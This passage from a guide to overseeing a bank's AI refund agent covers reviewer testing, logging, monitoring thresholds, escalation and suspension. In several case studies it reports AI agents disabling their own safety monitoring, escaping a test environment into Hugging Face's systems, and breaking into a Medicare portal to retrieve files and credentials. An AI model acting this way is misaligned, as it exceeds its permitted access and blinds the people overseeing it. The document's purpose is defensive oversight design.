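
0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

so the true rate probably lies between about 61 and 79 percent. Halving that margin would take 400 planted errors. If the bank splits the 100 evenly between the start and the end of shifts, each half has a margin of about 13 points, so only a large drop would show up. And if just two people reviewed all the cases, the result describes those two and may not hold for their replacements.

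The estimate of residual risk should include the reviewers' catch rate. If two of the 200 held cases each day are wrong and the average amount is $700, a 70 percent catch rate leaves a loss of $420 a day, with a range of about $290 to $550. That is about as much as the $400 the bank expects to lose on refunds nobody reviews, so an estimate that assumed perfect reviewers would leave out about half the total loss.

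Planted cases also make errors more common, which probably keeps reviewers alert. The measured rate may not last once the tests stop, so the bank should keep planting cases.

### Amazon's added reviews

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) draws on press accounts to report that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) describes a broader measure,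 under which about 335 critical retail systems would need additional approvals and more documentation for 90 days. Internal documents called this "controlled friction".

Amazon disputes much of this in a statement, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a temporary rule for all changes to critical systems isn't a rule about AI tools. Amazon has confirmed that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an interruption to a cost-tracking service in December 2025. The Financial Times had linked the interruption to an AI coding tool, but Amazon attributes it to misconfigured access controls, not AI.

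By Amazon's account, the one incident that involved AI happened after an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The error got through even though a person stood between the AI and the live system. This is why the refund screen should show the date of the policy. According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, the internal documents also reportedly traced some failures to two-person approval of code changes that was missing or that engineers had bypassed. A busy team will eventually skip approval if the payment system doesn't enforce it.

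### Does approval mainly shift the blame?

Critics argue that human approval protects the company more than the customer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A refund reviewer fits this description because the reviewer's name is on the record of a wrong payment, even though the bank sets the workload and the supplier builds the model. Amazon described both the December event and the AI-related incident in March as "user error", although it said its systems had let the March error spread further than they should have.

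The charge that human approval mainly shifts blame is fair against some approval steps but not all. With the best of the four screens tested, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about three-quarters of the unsafe requests. With a bare permission prompt, Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven, and a control that weak shifts blame more than it prevents harm. A bank can find out which kind of approval step it has by planting errors and checking how many its reviewers catch.

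Defenders also argue that a named person takes more care, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias seems to vary with. But accountability can't help a reviewer find an error that the screen doesn't show. Regulators hold the bank and its executives responsible, whoever clicked the button, as defenders can point out, but a manager can still discipline the reviewer.

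The bank can settle much of this in the sign-off. If tests show that reviewers miss 30 percent of errors, the use-case owner accepts that rate as part of the residual risk, and a reviewer who makes an ordinary miss has not committed a breach. Reviewers are still accountable for approving cases they did not open. The head of customer service is responsible for staffing, including on the day when one person had to clear all 200 cases.

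## Monitoring and dashboards

Staff approve only the refund agent's largest payments. To find mistakes in the rest, the bank relies on monitoring, which means recording and measuring what the agent does. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly, for any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in use. Their report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops. Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and what the plan is once monitoring detects something odd.

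A company can log, test and audit an agent without monitoring it. Logging records what happened, but if a bank's log contains three weeks of split refunds and nobody has looked, the bank hasn't monitored the agent. Testing uses cases that somebody chose, mostly before launch, while monitoring covers whatever requests customers make. Auditors check afterwards whether the controls, including monitoring, worked.

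### What one record must contain

Suppose a customer complains in March about a refund from January. She had expected $700 for a canceled trip and got $650. To reconstruct what happened, the bank needs all of the following:

| Item | For this refund | What it lets the bank find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Her message, her login and the time | Whether the agent answered the complaint she made |
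| Versions | The model, instructions and refund policy in use that day | Which other refunds could have the same fault |
| Facts | The price of the trip and a $50 voucher, as the tools returned them | Whether the agent misread the data or the data was wrong |
| Tool call | Pay $700 to her current account | What the agent proposed before anyone changed it |
| Rule applied | Hold refunds above $500, with the rule's version and result | Whether the guardrail ran |
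| Approver | A name, a time, what the screen showed, and the change to $650 | Who reduced the amount, and why |
| Outcome | $650 paid, with the payment system's confirmation | Whether the money moved |

These items need a shared case number because several systems produce them. If the record held only the final payment, the bank might blame the agent for a staff member's decision. Rerunning the request wouldn't settle who made the decision, because an agent can respond differently to the same task.

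Storage is rarely the main limit for an agent like this. Even at one megabyte per case, the records would fill only about 730 gigabytes a year. Privacy is harder, because the most useful records are also the most revealing. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough to identify its user. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework suggests that banks consider data minimization, retention and deletion for each use of AI, and review them when the model, supplier, data or purpose changes.

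UK customers normally have 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, so the bank could keep the full record for somewhat longer than that and open it only to people investigating a case. Deleting everything after six months would prevent the bank from investigating some valid complaints, while keeping every message for ten years would put customers' privacy at risk for little benefit. The bank could keep a smaller record for longer, with amounts, versions, rules and decisions but no message text. Most dashboards need only the smaller record.

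### Six groups of indicators

An indicator is a number the bank calculates from these records. Almost any indicator can be misleading on its own, so the table includes an interpretation that looks harmless but may be wrong.

| Group | Indicator for the refund agent | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | Complaints about wrong refunds and refusals | Customers who give up don't complain |
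| Policy breaches | Refunds split to stay under $500 | A rise may only mean that staff have started looking |
| Blocked actions | Calls that each guardrail rejected | Zero can mean a well-behaved agent or a guardrail that is off |
| Human overrides | Held refunds that staff rejected or changed | A fall can mean a better agent or tired reviewers |
| Cost and volume | Requests, refunds and model fees per hour | A normal total can include many small wrong refunds |
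| Health of the controls | Planted errors caught; minutes since the last log entry | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

An ambiguous indicator often becomes clear when read alongside a second one. For example, if staff override the agent less often but still catch as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring differently, into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Their categories suit a whole industry, but one bank can't measure one agent's effects on society. A sign-off also requires monitoring whether the controls still work, and none of the six categories is devoted to that. If the bank's duplicate check stopped working without anyone noticing, the expected loss would rise from $146,000 to $584,000 a year.

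The people who use these indicators make different decisions, so they need different views.

Operators on duty check their dashboard minute by minute. It shows refunds over the past hour against the $10,000 stop threshold, the longest wait in the staff queue, blocked calls, and the time since the last log entry. Information that operators can't act on during their shift should go elsewhere.

The head of customer service, as use-case owner, needs a weekly view of overrides, complaints, cost per case and error rates from audited cases. It should show each figure beside the one in the sign-off. A wrong-refund rate of 0.7 percent is above the 0.5 percent the bank accepted, but looks excellent on its own. The view should also separate groups of customers, for reasons explained below.

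The risk committee meets quarterly to decide whether the residual risk is still acceptable. According to Morrison Foerster, internal reports under the OCC framework may include significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, customer compensation and the results of independent checks. For the refund agent, the first line could compare the quarter's losses with the $36,500 that the annual estimate implies.

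All three views should use the same definitions. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that teams calculate metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build common monitoring tools. Without shared definitions, an owner and a risk officer could also argue over two error rates that measure different things.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose that 1 percent of the refund agent's cases normally contain an error of some kind, such as a wrong refund, a wrong refusal or an inaccurate email. On 2,000 cases the bank expects 20 errors a day, but the number will vary by chance. If errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is

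√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.45

Three standard deviations above the average is 20 + 3 × 4.45, or about 33. An alarm that goes off above 33 errors would give a false alert on roughly one day in 390, or about once a year.

The alarm works well for large changes. If the error rate doubled to 2 percent, it would go off on the first day about 85 percent of the time. But if the rate rose to 1.3 percent, the alarm would have only about a 7 percent chance of going off each day, and the bank would wait around two weeks for it on average. A weekly count is better at finding small increases. The same calculation for 14,000 cases gives a threshold of 175 errors, and at an error rate of 1.3 percent the count would exceed it in about two weeks out of three.

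These figures assume that the bank finds every error. If staff instead audit 200 cases a day, they expect two errors, and the alarm goes off above six. A doubled error rate would then trigger it on only about one day in nine. A sample this small works poorly as a daily alarm, though it can still give the owner a fair monthly estimate.

The threshold also has to match the day's volume. On a Sunday with 1,000 cases, the threshold would be 19, and an alarm set at 33 would miss a serious fault. Errors that share a cause, such as one faulty card terminal, vary more than the formula allows and produce extra false alarms. A crowded dashboard also produces more false alarms, because forty independent indicators that each give about one a year will together give one about every nine days.

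Rare, severe events need separate alarms. If the agent emails one customer's transactions to another, the day's count goes from 20 to 21, and nobody looking at the total would notice. There are normally no such leaks, so the first one should trigger an alarm. So should the first refund above $500 without an approval, because it should be impossible and means that a guardrail has failed.

The total amount refunded needs an alarm because, if a fault makes the agent pay $500 on every request, staff may not discover the errors until a later audit. At the usual rate of requests, the total would reach the $10,000 threshold after 20 payments, or about 15 minutes.

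### Why most alerts can be false

An alarm on totals can't identify the bad cases. To find them, the bank needs a monitor that examines each case, probably an AI model. Rao and colleagues quote a researcher who warns that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

Suppose two of the day's 2,000 cases are harmful. The monitor catches 90 percent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On an average day, it correctly flags 1.8 cases and wrongly flags about 20, so only 8 percent of the roughly 22 alerts staff receive are real. When harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless cases can produce more false alerts than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

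| Monitor | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.8 | 20.0 | 8% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 2.0 | 20.0 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 47% |
| The first monitor, plus a second check that keeps 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 1.7 | 2.0 | 46% |

Flagging fewer harmless cases greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, while catching more harmful cases barely changes it. A second check is often the most efficient way to reduce these false alarms, because it can examine 22 cases more thoroughly than the first could examine 2,000. However, adding the second check raises the number of harmful cases missed each year from about 73 to about 106. The two monitors could miss more if they use the same model and make the same mistakes.

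The 8 percent figure depends on how common harm is. During an attack with 20 harmful cases a day, nearly half of the alerts would be real. Staff who have learned to dismiss alerts in quiet months will be badly prepared for this.

Handling twenty-two alerts a day at ten minutes each takes less than four hours, which the bank can spare for an agent in its high tier. But if all two hundred of its agents produced as many, staff would have 4,400 alerts a day to handle, which would take more than 700 hours.

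### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI originally focused its internal monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on those models' training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gaps in coverage were only part of the problem. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

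OpenAI's August account describes a new staged monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

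The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The August account doesn't give the number of alerts or the false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how many people such a system needs.

A bank that rents a model usually can't inspect its internal activity, but it can apply the staged design to messages and tool calls instead. It would need shorter deadlines, because the refund agent pays out about $3,300 in a normal hour.

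OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) listed four automated layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Auditing is particularly useful because it can find harm that no detector flagged, but it is slow. If staff audited 100 unflagged refund cases a day for 30 days and found no harm, there could still be two harmful cases a day among the rest, by the rule of three.

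Monitors, like guardrails, have to cover more than single actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. For the refund agent, reviewing a single session isn't enough, because a customer can split a claim across several conversations.

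OpenAI also monitors some of the agents that its customers build. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, sets out limits that reviewers should know about before they list a supplier's monitoring as a control:

- Coverage depends on how the agent connects to the model. For some requests the system can send an alert and stop the conversation, for others it can only send an alert, and requests through the Chat Completions interface get neither.
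- The checks run alongside the agent, so a payment may already have gone out when the alert arrives. Stopping the conversation doesn't reverse it.
- A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions.
- An alert may arrive without a reason, including when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data.
- The alerts don't add up to a complete audit history, so the customer has to keep its own records.

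The reason is missing as a direct result of privacy protection. A bank that has its supplier delete everything needs fuller records of its own to work out what an alert was about.

### Keeping monitoring out of the agent's reach

If an agent can change its own monitoring, the bank can't rely on a dashboard that shows no alerts. Even an agent with no hidden aim could remove an alert because it seems to get in the way of its task. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

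The refund agent should have no permission to edit or delete log entries, change thresholds, or decide who gets an alert. The payment system and the other tools should write the log under their own identities. The bank's coding agents may maintain the software that monitors the refund agent, so a person outside the team that runs the refund agent should approve any change to that software, even one that looks like tidying up. The head of customer service should not be able to raise the alarm threshold alone, because fewer alerts make the agent's owner look good.

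Permissions can be wrong, so the bank needs a way to detect missing log entries. Each night it can compare the log with the payment ledger, which the agent can't edit. If the ledger shows 1,500 refunds and the log shows 1,490, ten refunds were not logged. The bank can also set an alarm for gaps in the log, such as ten minutes without an entry when one normally arrives every minute.

### Measuring the oversight

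A bank can have accurate alerts that nobody opens. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose that companies measure their oversight of agents as well as the agents themselves, by tracking whether staff handle problems on time, the results of override drills, and the quality of approvals. For the refund agent, the bank could report the share of alerts that staff open within 15 minutes, the time from a stop order to the agent's last payment in a drill, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

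CASE also includes a condition for whether people can oversee a group of agents at all:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V_agents is the variety of agent behavior that needs attention, V_human is the variety that people can handle unaided, and G is how much tools such as automatic sorting and summaries multiply people's capacity. The condition has to hold at the busiest time, and Telukunta and colleagues would block deployment if it didn't. They concede that these quantities are hard to estimate precisely.

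The bank can use a cruder version based on working time. Its 22 alerts a day are manageable, but if a faulty card terminal sets off 100 alerts in an hour, staff have almost 17 hours of work. Software that groups alerts from the same terminal could reduce the 100 to one, which is what a high G means in practice. But grouping can hide an unrelated fraud among the other 99, so someone should still check a few cases from each group.

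Another proposal extends the error budget, which software engineers use to decide how much failure to allow in a service. If the target is that a share *T* of *N* decisions should be right, the budget is (1 − *T*) × *N* errors. The company gives an agent more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and less as it runs out. With a target of 99 percent and 60,000 requests in 30 days, the refund agent could make 600 errors. At its normal error rate it would make about that many, so by chance it would exceed the budget in about half of all months. A target of 98.5 percent allows 900 errors. If the agent made 600 errors by the middle of the month, the bank could cut the refund limit from $500 to $200.

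An error budget counts a leaked transaction history the same as a refund that is $5 short, unless the bank weights errors by severity. Severe events should stay outside the budget.

Some evidence suggests that measuring oversight is useful. Telukunta and colleagues studied 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that weaknesses in oversight played some part in 69 percent. That figure relies on classifications by AI models, with the first author settling disagreements, and on public records, which overrepresent spectacular failures. They also report, from their experience running agents at large companies, that override and rollback controls stayed useful only when staff practiced using them. They didn't test whether companies that measure their oversight have fewer failures.

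A bank probably can't buy these measures as part of an ordinary monitoring product. Telukunta and colleagues checked the public documentation of nine such products and found full support for human oversight in only one.

### How a dashboard can look healthy while harm grows

Suppose that 100 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily customers write in Spanish, and an update raises the error rate for them from 1 to 10 percent. Their daily errors rise from one to ten, and the total for all customers rises from 20 to 29. That is still below the threshold of 33, so the dashboard stays green. A separate count for these customers would reveal the problem on the first day. The owner's weekly view should therefore separate groups, even though this will cause some extra false alarms.

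A bank can miss a slow rise in errors if it keeps updating what it considers normal. If errors increase by 5 percent a month and the bank recalculates its alarm threshold from the previous month's errors, the alarm will rarely go off. After a year the agent makes 36 errors a day instead of 20, and the threshold has risen from 33 to more than 50. If the bank keeps the error rate from the sign-off as its baseline, the threshold stays at 33, and by then the alarm would go off on most days.

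Some indicators improve because the agent is causing harm. If it splits large refunds into smaller ones, fewer cases reach the staff queue, waiting times fall and customers are happy. If it wrongly refuses people who then give up, the bank pays out less and the cost per case goes down. Staff should therefore regularly read a random sample of complete cases, including refusals, before seeing how the dashboard scored them.

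Separate dashboards for each agent can miss a failure that spreads between agents. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario, based on types of failure in their collection, in which a company uses thousands of agents to handle IT problems. One agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and writes its conclusion to a shared store. Other agents read the entry, accept it as fact, and start locking accounts and isolating devices. Staff receive thousands of plausible tickets with no sign of a common cause, while the dashboards still show every agent as healthy.

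An alarm on the total number of locked accounts across the company would have exposed the failure, and so would a record of where each entry in the shared store came from. The bank would face a similar risk if its refund agent read warnings written by its fraud agent, because one wrong warning could make the refund agent refuse refunds to hundreds of customers. The bank would probably have to build that monitoring itself. Telukunta and colleagues examined 22 tools for running and monitoring agents and found that none fully covered interactions between agents and only three covered them in part.

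## Escalation and suspension

When monitoring detects a problem with the refund agent, someone has to decide whether the agent keeps working, and the operator who notices the problem may not have the authority to decide. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority, under a rule that sets when, to whom and how fast. Suspension means stopping the agent, or removing some of its powers, until someone with authority reverses the decision.

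### The five parts of an escalation rule

Suppose refunds exceed $10,000 in an hour. Under the bank's rule, software blocks further payments and phones the duty manager, who has 15 minutes to decide whether payments stay off. If the manager doesn't decide in time, payments stay off and the software phones the head of customer service. The rule has five parts:

- Trigger: more than $10,000 in an hour. Staff can check a number, whereas they could argue for an hour about "unusual activity".
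- Recipient: the duty manager, one named person on each shift. If the message goes to a group of twelve, each of them may assume that someone else is dealing with it.
- Deadline: 15 minutes to make a decision. Answering the phone doesn't count as one.
- Authority to act: the manager can keep payments off without asking anyone.
- Default: payments stay off if nobody responds.

An alert means only that something may be wrong. Most of the bank's 22 daily alerts about individual cases are false, and an operator can close those alone. Approving a single action is also different from escalating. An employee reviewing a $700 refund decides only about that payment. If she notices that six customers have sent the same hotel receipt that morning, she has to escalate as well as reject their refunds, because the agent may already have paid smaller claims on the same receipt.

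### A severity scale for the refund agent

The bank needs different rules for one inaccurate email and for an attacker who controls the agent. Four levels are probably enough:

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Minor | One wrong refund or inaccurate email | Customer service team leader | End of the next working day | The case goes on the head of customer service's weekly list, and the agent keeps working |
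| 2. Moderate | More than 33 errors in a day, or a failure of the duplicate check | Head of customer service, with a risk reviewer | Four hours | Software lowers the refund limit from $500 to $200 |
| 3. Serious | Refunds above $10,000 in an hour, or any refund above $500 without approval | Duty manager, then head of customer service | 15 minutes | Software has already blocked payments, and they stay off |
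| 4. Critical | One customer's data sent to another, signs that an attacker controls the agent, or a payment after a stop order | The senior executive who approved the agent, with security and legal | 15 minutes | Software or the first person to notice has already stopped the agent, and it stays stopped |

The escalation level should depend on how bad the problem could become. One misdirected email affects two customers, but it may be the first of many. Staff who are unsure should choose the higher level, since they can easily lower it later.

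Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent without approval, even if restarting it requires several people to agree. The policy should also protect staff who stop it in good faith and turn out to be wrong. A duty manager who expects blame for a needless stop will wait for proof while the agent keeps making payments.

### What a delay costs

The bank can calculate the most it could lose before the agent stops:

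exposure = actions per hour × largest loss per action × hours until the agent stops

At 83 actions an hour and $500 each, four hours cost up to about $167,000, or nearly $700 a minute. If the payment system caps refunds at $5,000 an hour, the same four hours cost at most $20,000, unless the cap resets on the hour. In that case, a fault that runs from 9:30 to 1:30 covers parts of five clock hours and can cost $25,000.

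An hourly cap of $5,000 only slows the loss, because a faulty agent can pay out another $5,000 in the next hour. If reaching the cap also suspends payments, the loss stops at $5,000.

A cap this low will sometimes stop an agent that is working correctly. The agent pays about $3,300 in refunds in a normal hour, so it would pay about $6,700 in legitimate refunds if requests doubled. A fault that paid every refund twice would produce the same total in a normal hour. That total is above the $5,000 cap and below the bank's $10,000 threshold, so neither limit distinguishes the fault from a busy hour. The average payment per request would be $40 in the busy hour and $80 in the faulty one, so the bank should add a trigger based on that average.

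The hours in the formula include the time to notice the fault, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop. If every refund is $500, the total reaches $10,000 after about 15 minutes. If the manager then takes 15 minutes to decide and the stop needs another five minutes to take effect, the bank could lose about $24,000. Blocking payments automatically at the threshold keeps the loss to about $10,000.

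The formula doesn't cover harm that the bank can't price. An agent that emails the wrong customer's transactions in every case would affect 83 people an hour, and a payment cap wouldn't stop it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The software used fixed rules rather than AI, but a company could easily repeat Knight's mistakes with an agent. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

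A technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An earlier change had disabled the check that made the old code on that server stop trading when a customer's order was complete. The server kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades.

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the trading system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them.

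When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Over the 45 minutes, Knight took on an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

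Knight's technical staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading and losing about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With a rule to disconnect first, staff could have looked for the fault after trading had stopped.

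Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other causes. If the refund agent pays twice after a timeout, the bank should fix the timeout and also find out why no control blocked the second payment.

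### Ways of stopping an agent

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorized person must always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that companies can't trace a model's behavior to its training data or weights, so they should assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, and use controls outside the model to limit what it can reach.

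Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. The argument is still sound, because a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation may fail when the bank needs it, as the freeze at Replit did. The bank should therefore be able to stop the refund agent through the payment and access systems.

The bank can stop the agent in three ways:

- Remove one permission. With its payment tool switched off, the agent can still answer questions and pass refunds to staff. This suits a payment fault but wouldn't stop a data leak by email.
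- Switch to read-only mode. The agent can look up accounts and recommend a refund to staff, but it can't pay or email anyone. This works if its recommendations are still sound.
- Stop it fully. The bank cancels the agent's identity so that every tool rejects its calls. This is the right choice when an attacker may be in control or nobody knows the cause.

Even a full stop may not take effect immediately. Payments may already be in a queue, and some systems accept a digital key until it expires, even after someone cancels it. If the key lasts an hour, the agent could pay another 83 refunds.

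### Half-finished tasks and the manual fallback

If a case takes two minutes, the agent is working on about three at any moment. Letting them finish before a planned update is sensible. During a fault, it could mean three more wrong payments, so the bank should stop the agent at once and have staff sort out what remains:

| Where the agent stopped | What could go wrong | What staff do |
| --- | --- | --- |
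| Before proposing a refund | The customer waits for an answer that never comes | Take the case from the beginning |
| After proposing a refund, before sending it | The payment goes out when the agent restarts | Cancel the proposal and decide again |
| After sending a payment, before confirmation | Staff or the restarted agent pay again | Check the payment ledger first |
| After paying, before telling the customer | The customer complains and gets a second refund | Send the email |
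| While a refund waits for approval | Staff approve it on the basis of the agent's wrong facts | Check the facts in the bank's own records |

The next day's 2,000 requests will arrive even if the agent is suspended. Handling them by hand takes about 17 people, if each case takes three minutes and each person does six hours of careful work a day. With only ten people, the bank clears 1,200 requests a day and the backlog grows by 800. The fallback plan should therefore put reports of unauthorized payments first, because they have short legal deadlines, followed by customers who urgently need the money.

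Read-only mode can make the backlog much smaller. If the agent's recommendations cut the work to one minute per case, six people can handle the day's requests. But tired staff may accept faulty recommendations, so the bank should use this mode only when it knows that the fault is not in the recommendations.

### Why the stop needs a rehearsal

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests that banks may both document and test suspension, recovery and escalation for more consequential or autonomous uses. A drill can show whether the duty manager's login works on a Sunday night, which a written procedure can't. It might also show that the manager needs nine minutes to find the right screen and that queued payments continue for another 12. In a real fault, those 21 minutes could cost $14,600.

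Some drills should use the live agent, because a test copy may not have the same payment queue or digital keys. At the normal rate, a ten-minute stop delays about 14 customers, and staff can be ready to help them. The drill should include the restart, when the agent may repeat payments it has already made. It should also test the escalation rule by having the duty manager deliberately not answer the phone, to check that the call reaches the head of customer service 15 minutes later.

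### When an automatic stop does more harm

Automatic suspension will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. Suppose a manager needs half an hour to investigate an alarm. Stopping payments for that time delays about 42 customers, which costs the bank $420 if each delay costs $10 in staff time and goodwill. Letting a faulty agent continue could cost up to $20,800. If faults typically cost that much, stopping would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 50 were real. If a typical fault cost only $2,000 in that half hour, about one alarm in five would have to be real.

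This calculation counts only the bank's costs. If the agent stops at 8 p.m. and nobody checks it until 8 a.m., at the average rate about 1,000 customers wait overnight, and some may need the money for rent. A suspension therefore needs its own deadline, by which someone must restart the agent or bring in the fallback staff.

Shutting some agents down completely is more dangerous than restricting them. If an agent that blocks stolen cards goes offline, thieves can keep spending. The bank should instead stop the agent from unblocking cards but let it keep blocking them. Even at Knight, disconnecting the faulty system would have had a drawback, because it usually handled about 1 percent or more of all trading in listed US shares.

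An attacker could also cause a stop on purpose. Twenty accounts that each obtain $500 in the same hour would bring the total to $10,000, and the next refund would stop the service for everyone. If the problem involves one shop or card terminal, the bank can reduce this risk by suspending refunds only for that shop or terminal. Staff also need to review each false stop, and if false stops happen every week, they will learn to restart the agent without checking why it stopped.

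Automatic suspension of payments is worth having for the refund agent, because most refunds can wait half an hour and the bank may never recover money it pays out by mistake.

### The Medicare breach

Escalation can also fail between organizations. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to the portal, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's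 medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents presented to Australia's parliament. The breach took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, at least 29 days after documenting the breach. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that.

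The first delay was a failure of monitoring, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. OpenAI knew about the breach during the 29 days, so that delay was a failure of escalation. It sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later, although the agency has a 24-hour security center.

The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An organization that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. A first report will often be incomplete, so the sender should separate what it has ruled out from what it hasn't yet checked, and correct mistakes quickly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*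 (2026), the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI, 12 days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (2026), Hashim considers the late disclosure more troubling than the hack. That seems right, although OpenAI might have moved faster if it had found patient records. A company often can't judge how serious a breach is without help from the organization whose systems its agent entered. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

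*Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027. Until then, a bank can write into its contract with a model supplier a reporting deadline and a phone number that someone answers at night. The bank also needs its own contact point for outsiders who discover that one of its agents has harmed them.

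### Duties to report incidents

Banks have much less discretion than OpenAI had. The legal team should know in advance which of these duties could apply to the refund agent:

| Rule | What the bank must report | First deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US banking regulators' incident notification rule | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has happened |
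| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major technology incident | Four hours after the bank classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware |
| GDPR, in its EU and UK versions | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the bank becomes aware, where feasible |
| UK FCA rules | Matters with a serious regulatory impact | Immediately |
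| MAS rules on technology risk | A malfunction or security incident with a severe and widespread effect on operations, or a material effect on service to customers | One hour after discovery |

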